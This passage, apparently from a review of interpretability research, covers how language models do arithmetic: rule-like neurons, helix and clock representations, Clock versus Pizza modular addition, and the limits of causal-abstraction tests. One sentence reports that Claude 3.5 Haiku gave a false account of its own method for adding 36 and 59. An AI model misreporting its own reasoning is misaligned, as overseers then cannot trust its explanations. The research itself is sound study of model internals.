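*N* is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the right answer has the highest logit. *N*(nothing) is the value of *N* when every component is replaced by an average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This doesn't mean that it got 96% of problems right, because it gets a problem wrong whenever another token's logit is even slightly higher than the right answer's.

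The feedforward layers contain far more neurons than the task needs. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation across 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active, over all pairs of numbers, and saw stripes, blocks and grids. They sorted the patterns into types of rule:

- A range rule applies when one of the numbers, or the result, falls within certain limits, such as 240 to 270.
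- A remainder rule applies when a number or result leaves a given remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- A digit rule applies when a number or result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens column.
- An equality rule applies when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, it can promote the answer 0.
- A rule used only for division promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

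They could match 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of the problems that most activated it fit the rule. This threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. For example, about half of all problems have an even first number, so a rule that picks out those problems would fit about 50% of the problems that most activate an unrelated neuron.

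### How rules add up to 158

Some neurons promote answers directly. One in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the numbers in the problem, such as when the first number is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

Suppose that two digit rules join the range rule on 226 − 68, and that each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it:

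| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Last digit is 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer wins although none of the rules identifies it. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and by different amounts.

These rules describe when the neurons are active, but not how the network arrives at the information that activates them, so some of the arithmetic remains unexplained. A neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless the network has already compared the sizes of 226 and 68, at least roughly. Similarly, the result ends in 8 only because of how the final digits, 6 and 8, combine.

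Nikankin and colleagues showed that the neurons contribute to the model's accuracy. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a bigger drop than on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. In another test, they switched off neurons whose rules fit a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit.

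The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. The researchers tested whether Llama3-8B gets problems wrong because too few rules apply to them. They compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong, and on average the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons. Those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of its training. The final rules appeared gradually. At each point, the neurons still in the rules at the end of training already supplied an average of 79% of the rules' contribution, and switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. But Pythia-6.9B was poor at arithmetic even after training, getting 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions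 right. Llama3-8B, which got 97% and 96%, might have developed differently.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, compared with 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger numbers and no instructions in the prompt.

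Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models represent a number. They found that a number's vector is close to a combination of nine values:

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

*C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first value grows steadily with *a*, and each cosine and sine pair places *a* on a circle, returning to the same point every *T* numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

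They propose that the models add by combining angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 15, the dials would read:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Combined angle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | It is 42 |

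The last dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 42 into 41. On the dial with ten numbers per turn, they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models gain accuracy from combining dials, much as people do by writing digits instead of using a slide rule.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix. While the model computed a sum, the researchers replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's approximation of the vector for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the new number's actual vector. An approximation from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09.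 A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than PCA on some other tasks, including integer division, so the vectors probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the final position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that it uses identities such as

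cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Without that step, their evidence shows that helices go in and a helix comes out, which a large set of learned rules could also produce. They accept that the clock method might be one of several the models use. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### One path for size and another for the last digit

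*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model gave a false account of its method for this sum. Its actual method starts with two paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit, as a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer. The model doesn't have to carry a digit from the units column to the tens column, because the size estimate already includes the carry.

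The 6-and-9 feature works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise, but the model also uses it outside written sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seemed to predict the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6.

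Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. These examples show that the model can reuse a piece of arithmetic, but not how often it does.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied don't use robust algorithms, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text. Both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and many of their findings are compatible, even though the two teams describe their results very differently.

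A rule such as "the sum ends in 2" repeats every ten numbers. A neuron that takes the ten-number dial as input and is active only near one point on it would follow exactly this rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted their output activity, so they may have described the same neurons at different stages. Lindsey and colleagues' last-digit path also corresponds to the ten-number dial, and their size path corresponds to the line and the slowest dial.

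Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes the sum before it chooses an answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J builds a representation of the sum and then uses it to produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe rules in the middle and late layers that each make certain answers more likely, and the order of these rules doesn't matter. The patching experiments on GPT-J favour a separate stage for the sum, but the results for Llama3.1-8B are weaker, which makes rules that act directly on the answer more plausible in that model.

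*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two views. It sorts earlier studies into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, then proposes a layer-by-layer account of how LLaMA-3-8B adds multi-digit numbers.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more general procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, for example, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass (Goodfire, *a geometric calculator*). It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving six places round it. To add, it uses representations of numbers that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, not every 12. It uses the same mechanism for other cyclic concepts.

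This is good evidence against the model having a separate set of rules for every task. It also shows the risk of inferring a procedure from the shape of a representation, since the model represents the months as a circle but doesn't use that circle for the addition.

Different models may also need different explanations. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might not work like theirs. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) examines a one-layer transformer trained only on addition. This model processes the digits in separate, parallel streams and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

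### What makes a set of rules an algorithm

In the broad sense, a fixed set of rules is already an algorithm, and so is a table of memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention an extreme version, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. People who ask whether a model uses an algorithm usually want to know whether it does better than this. Three properties set column addition apart from such a table:

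| | Lookup table | Bag of heuristics | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99, a million for numbers up to 999 | Thousands of rules | 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying |
| Reusable intermediate results | None | Possible | A digit and a carry from each column |
| Longer inputs | No answers | Answers only where the rules still apply | Correct at any length, given enough steps |

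Compactness depends on how much detail the explanation includes. "Represent each number on several dials, combine the angles and read off the sum" is very short, but leaves out how the network combines the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described GPT-J's neurons in detail. They fitted a formula to the input of each of the 4,587 most important neurons, and the formulas kept about 75% of the performance those neurons gave on their own. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 in total. At this level of detail, the explanation is longer than a table of every sum they tested, which would have only 10,000 entries.

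That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the same neurons may also help with other tasks. But it shows why counting parts can't settle the question. In small networks, researchers can also look for a drop in complexity during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to generalise, usually becoming simpler in the process. Nikankin and colleagues saw only gradual change in Pythia-6.9B, though their earliest saved version could already do some arithmetic.

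Of the signs that a model follows an algorithm, language models show reuse most clearly. A lookup table can't use its entry for 36 + 59 to work out 46 + 59, and in a pure vote among rules, each rule contributes only to the final answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6-and-9 feature, however, contributes to sums, dates and measurements. When the model completed "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as an answer but also contributed to later features that used 9 as a step towards 27. Llama's month calculation reuses a whole addition. These cases are inconsistent with a collection of unrelated rules, even if individual rules perform much of the computation.

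The results for longer inputs are harder to interpret. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 can't help with 1,158, but a rule about last digits could still apply. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems with single-token answers, so their experiments don't test this. *Rune article companion*, an informal and unreviewed experiment, illustrates the problem with a Llama model that had to continue a sequence of 15-digit numbers rising by one each time. The model read each number as five three-digit tokens. Its accuracy was at most 18.75% when a carry had to cross from one token to another, as when 314582706999999 becomes 314582707000000. Column addition would treat that carry like any other. The model's most common mistake was to repeat the previous number.

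A model that fails on long inputs may still follow an algorithm, though. The networks that Li and colleagues studied combined shuffles systematically and still failed on long sequences, as any method must when it runs out of layers. Researchers need to check whether accuracy falls where the proposed procedure would run out of steps or where the inputs stop resembling the training data.

A model can also combine algorithms and heuristics. A child doing column addition follows an algorithm, but has usually memorised the single-digit sums it relies on, such as 6 + 9 = 15. Similarly, if a language model writes out a long sum column by column, a bag of heuristics could supply the digits while the written steps follow an algorithm. Finding heuristics inside a single forward pass therefore wouldn't show how the model reached the whole answer.

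## Whether one algorithm can be singled out

Researchers may have good evidence that a network follows an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics, and still find that two different algorithms fit that evidence. One example is small networks trained on modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 10 + 3 is 1. Researchers have worked out two procedures for this task in detail.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

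Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer can solve modular addition by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, that similar networks learn.

Both procedures start by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so the number *a* goes at the point (cos 30°*a*, sin 30°*a*). For 10 + 3, this puts 10 at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, which is (0, 1).

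The Clock adds the two angles, *A* and *B*. It gets the cosine of their sum from the identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect GPT-J uses, and the sine from a similar one:

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 300° and 90°, the results are 0.87 and 0.5. This is the point at 30°, which is the position of the number 1. The network then scores every candidate answer *c* by how close it is to that point:

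Clock score = cos(30°(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the far side of the dial, scores −1.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The average of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1.

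The doubling matters because the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. The pair 6 and 7 also adds up to 1 on this dial, but its midpoint lies at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

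The Pizza's scores have an extra factor, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

Pizza score = |cos(15°(*a* − *b*))| × cos(30°(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This makes the score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are:

| Sum | Hours between the inputs | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
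| 11 + 2 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, both procedures choose the right answer, because the extra factor shrinks every candidate's score equally. In the last row, the inputs are directly opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre. The Pizza therefore gives every candidate a score of 0 and can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

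Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs nearly are. The networks reduce the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

### Telling Clock from Pizza in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer with normal attention learned the Clock, while one that always gave both inputs equal attention learned the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza only needs an absolute value, which a feedforward layer can easily compute.

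They used two measurements to tell the procedures apart. The first, distance irrelevance, concerns the score for the right answer:

distance irrelevance = average spread of scores among pairs with the same gap / spread of scores among all pairs

If the gap between the inputs completely determined the score, this value would be 0. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention.

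The other measurement, gradient symmetry, compares the effects of small changes to the two input vectors. In the Pizza, a small change to either vector has the same effect because only their average matters. In the Clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the value of the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, the fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the normal one 0.33.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced each network to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain gaps, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. The normal network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. With three circles, the fixed-attention network scored 91.4% and the normal network scored 100%.

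For the single-circle versions of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though the network wasn't using the Clock. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit.

The team then trained many networks with different widths and with attention between the two extremes. The procedure they learned switched sharply from one to the other as these settings changed. Many networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some used neither procedure, placing the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

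Distance irrelevance was typically below 0.4 for the Pizza and above 0.4 for the Clock. This boundary describes the networks the team saw and doesn't follow from the formulas. The Clock formula predicts the same score for every right answer, but in the normal network these scores varied with the sum of the inputs, perhaps because the last step was imperfect.

One step of the Pizza explanation was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the feedforward layer's output for every possible input to confirm that the layer doubles the angle. This showed what the layer computes but not how, which the 2024 paper investigates.

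### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. This can be used to add 10 and 3 modulo 12. Their sum leaves a remainder of 1 after either division. From 0 to 11, the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 are 1, 4, 7 and 10 after division by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 after division by 4. Only 1 is in both groups, so it is the answer.

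This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron is active for a set of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and combining several circles singles out the right answer. They prove that the number of circles needed to distinguish the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The trained networks followed this pattern closely.

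They tested feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs. Once they had adjusted for the different circles, the inputs to first-layer neurons looked much the same in all the designs. In many of the feedforward networks, they could replace the neurons' inputs with simple waves without reducing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves.

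McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm a template that can be implemented in different ways. They compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can write using different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza are still different implementations of the template.

Which description is better depends on what someone wants to predict. Researchers can use the template to predict roughly how many circles a network will need for a bigger dial. But to predict which sums a network will get wrong if they remove all but one circle, they also need to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza. This is Pylyshyn's problem of choosing the basic steps, and more data wouldn't settle it. Harder cases arise when two explanations at the same level of detail contradict each other and both pass the same test.

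### Swapping one value

Two systems that give the same answers are only weakly equivalent, so researchers need a stricter test of whether a network follows an algorithm. One such test is causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019 and Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If researchers change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network, the two should give the same output.

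One such test is to patch the carry from one sum into another. If column addition on 27 + 64 uses the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, it gives 81 instead of 91. A network that adds this way should also answer 81 when a researcher swaps in the activations from 18 + 11 that she thinks represent the carry.

She then repeats the test on many pairs of sums and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

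accuracy = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps

An exact causal abstraction would score 100% on every possible swap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this all-or-nothing definition makes it hard to discuss partial explanations.

The researcher also has to find the carry, which the network may spread across many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a common method, distributed alignment search. It rotates the network's vector into new coordinates, swaps some of them between the two runs, and rotates the result back. A training process looks for the rotation that makes the most swaps succeed. Because the search trains the mapping to pass the test, a high score partly reflects how good the search was.

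### Many explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Several procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas of this kind, counting only those that a network of this depth could implement.

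They first looked for explanations by starting from circuits. They tried every subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing two of the candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

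The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

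These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so the 159 mappings involve only two algorithms. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may contribute little when the whole network runs. XOR has only four input combinations, so rival algorithms have few chances to behave differently.

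When two different algorithms both score perfectly, a perfect score can't prove which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues also searched the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers had only three neurons each, though, and nobody can search a language model that completely.

### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues used fairly simple mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as researchers like, provided that it is reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then fit any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

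- The possible inputs form a countable set, as pieces of text do.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the exact input.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if a layer's activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute whatever any algorithm would have computed from that input. After a swap, the mapping can produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The mapping is then computing the algorithm itself, so the test reveals almost nothing about the network's own procedure.

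The proof only shows that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in practice by training mappings. One experiment used the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model chooses between two names. The proposed algorithm records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to choose the answer.

Of the Pythia language models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million weights, only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. These models had only random weights, so they had not learned any procedure for choosing names. This result goes beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

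The mapping also affected conclusions about where a network stores information. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings worked worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the relevant information was harder to find there. The difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

One proposed algorithm, which began by copying the first input, didn't fit in practice. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of mapping. Further experiments suggested that the mapping wasn't powerful enough, since the network seemed to contain the information. "Any algorithm" is therefore a claim about what is possible in principle, but the untrained language models still show that a high score can be meaningless.

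### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the names task, linear mappings became more successful at about the same time in training as the largest model learned the task, while the most complicated mapping worked almost perfectly throughout. This suggests that linear mappings were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been partly solving the task themselves.

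The restriction to linear mappings assumes that networks represent the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a variable in its computation, although small recurrent networks do use them. Linear mappings may therefore be a sensible choice for language models, but a researcher who uses only these could miss an algorithm whose variables the network represents non-linearly.

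Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how a swap can succeed by joining two unrelated parts of a network's activity. Suppose a network contains a number *d* that is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but the network never uses *d*. It also contains a number *s* that is normally 0. If *s* rises above 1, the answer goes up by ten, and if *s* falls below −1, the answer goes down by ten.

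A linear mapping can describe these two numbers in different coordinates, *u* = *d* and *v* = *s* − *d*, so that *s* = *u* + *v*. On 27 + 64, which has a carry, *u* is 1 and *v* is −1. If a researcher replaces *u* with −1, its value on 18 + 11, and keeps *v* the same, then *s* becomes −2 and the answer drops from 91 to 81. Column addition predicts exactly this change, even though the network never used *d*.

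Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a mapping like this exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs form tight enough clusters along one of them. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

They found what seems to be a real case in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry in this model, but swaps worked much better when they added a linear step affecting just two coordinates. They then moved the model's activations within those two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten.

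Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Llama therefore seems to add without relying on this carry, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The team could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not part of column addition.

They ran a similar analysis on how Pythia-1B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the direction that changed the verb, as it should if the model uses the same information for both. Researchers can therefore check for this problem, but they have to do more than report how many swaps succeeded.

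*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes to a network's representation leave a given abstraction intact. It assumes that the abstraction is correct, so it can't help researchers choose between rival algorithms.

### Preferring the simpler account

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. This would rule out mappings that contain a whole algorithm of their own. But researchers must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler mapping, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation, and in their experiments, choosing by simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

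*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on both sides. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that carries a task's answer, meaning that swapping those components between two runs usually changes the output as predicted. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to choose between two names. In each of five models with the same design, exactly one pair of heads was enough. So the smallest set can be unique, at least when researchers fix what counts as success.

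But the answer depends on that choice. With a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three, even though they differed only in their random starting conditions. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. All were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

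This kind of simplicity also concerns where the network holds an answer, and two heads could compute that answer by any of several procedures. Training is not guaranteed to produce the simplest algorithm, either. The Pizza algorithm needs only an absolute value where the Clock algorithm needs multiplication, but networks with normal attention can still learn the Clock.

### Predictions for new inputs

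Explanations that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear mappings on sentences with names that weren't in the mappings' training data. The mappings now did badly, which suggests they had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the algorithm's variables.

The new inputs have to differ in the relevant way, which here means having unfamiliar names. The same mappings had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on held-out examples would not have caught the problem. A mapping could also generalise to new names and still rely on a parasite feature like Llama's carry.

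The best predictions follow from the steps of the procedure itself. The Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock, would produce errors on input pairs that are nearly opposite. Researchers could likewise tell rival state-tracking mechanisms apart because each would lead to different mistakes on long sequences. XOR is a much harder case because it has so few inputs on which candidate algorithms could differ.

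He and colleagues work out how much evidence an experiment needs. For any claim about a network's mechanism, they consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. They call the information that a single trial provides against this rival *D*\*. If *α* is the acceptable risk of a false claim, then

average number of trials ≥ log(1/*α*) / *D*\*

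If *D*\* is 0.1 and the acceptable risk is 5%, researchers need at least 30 trials on average. If *D*\* is 0, no number of trials is enough, and they need a different kind of experiment.

He and colleagues describe two networks, one with loops and the other a simple chain. Both always have the same pattern of inputs and outputs, so testing only those can never distinguish them. When the researchers recorded one internal unit, about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. When they recorded all four, about four trials were enough.

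They also applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 billion to 7.6 billion weights. They established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of the audits used resources within the range they had registered in advance. This is good evidence that researchers can settle specific claims about large models. But a typical claim was that a small set of attention heads carries an answer, which is much less than a complete algorithm. The method also can't fix a badly chosen claim. It could establish beyond reasonable doubt that swapping a supposed carry changes the answer by ten, even if that carry is really a parasite feature.

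### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up the search for a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets an engineer predict and control a network, it may not matter that another would also work.

This is reasonable when the explanations describe different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues' template and the Pizza algorithm do. A network can also run several procedures in parallel, so different explanations can be true of different parts of it.

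Relying on one explanation is riskier when two compete at the same level. An engineer who explains Llama's addition by a carry could change answers by ten whenever she liked, so the explanation would meet her standard for control. But she would be wrong to expect that disabling the carry would make the model fail on sums that need one. People often want explanations for situations they haven't tested, where rival explanations are most likely to lead to different decisions.

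### Stating the assumptions

Some researchers now want papers to state the assumptions under which their evidence supports their conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow this idea from economics, where a paper on a policy's effect usually explains why its data show the effect and not just a correlation. They argue that a high score for an explanation does not show that the proposed mechanism is the real cause.

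They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. One assumption in causal abstraction is that the search found a genuine match between the network and the algorithm rather than a statistical accident.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Eight relied fully or partly on a score instead. They chose the papers themselves and only one person classified them, so the result may not represent the field. In their second audit, two people reviewed 30 papers but saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the rest of each paper.

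In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal of five principles for moving from observations of a network to claims about its mechanisms. They argue that neuroscience has faced many of the same difficulties.

If a paper lists its assumptions, other researchers know what to test, though the assumptions may still be false. A paper claiming that Llama carries the 1 would have to state that the model's addition depends on the directions swapped in the experiment. Anyone could then remove those directions and see that the model still gets 98.8% of its sums right.

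## What algorithmic explanation adds to behavioural evaluation

Establishing which algorithm a network follows takes a lot of work, even when researchers state all their assumptions. A developer might reasonably ask why she shouldn't just test the model's answers.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen sums, using numbers up to 99, and it gets them all right. She can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 0.3% of such sums wrong. But this estimate only applies to sums picked in the same way. A model that uses a lookup table could pass her test and have no answer for 127 + 15, while one that uses column addition would also get 127 + 15 right. To predict what the model will do with larger numbers, she needs to know something about its procedure.

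*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that did equally well on a task could solve it in very different ways internally.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning to researchers who compare language models with people, but still see a use for behavioural tests. They recommend tasks on which rival theories predict different results, and comparisons between several models or between altered versions of one model.

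### Controlling how hard a problem is

Such a test can control how many steps a problem needs. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* does this by representing each calculation as a diagram called an algebraic circuit, in which each addition or multiplication combines two earlier values. These circuits describe problems, unlike the circuits that researchers look for inside networks. A circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain from an input to the answer.

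| Calculation | Operations | Size | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ((3 + 5) × 2) + 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

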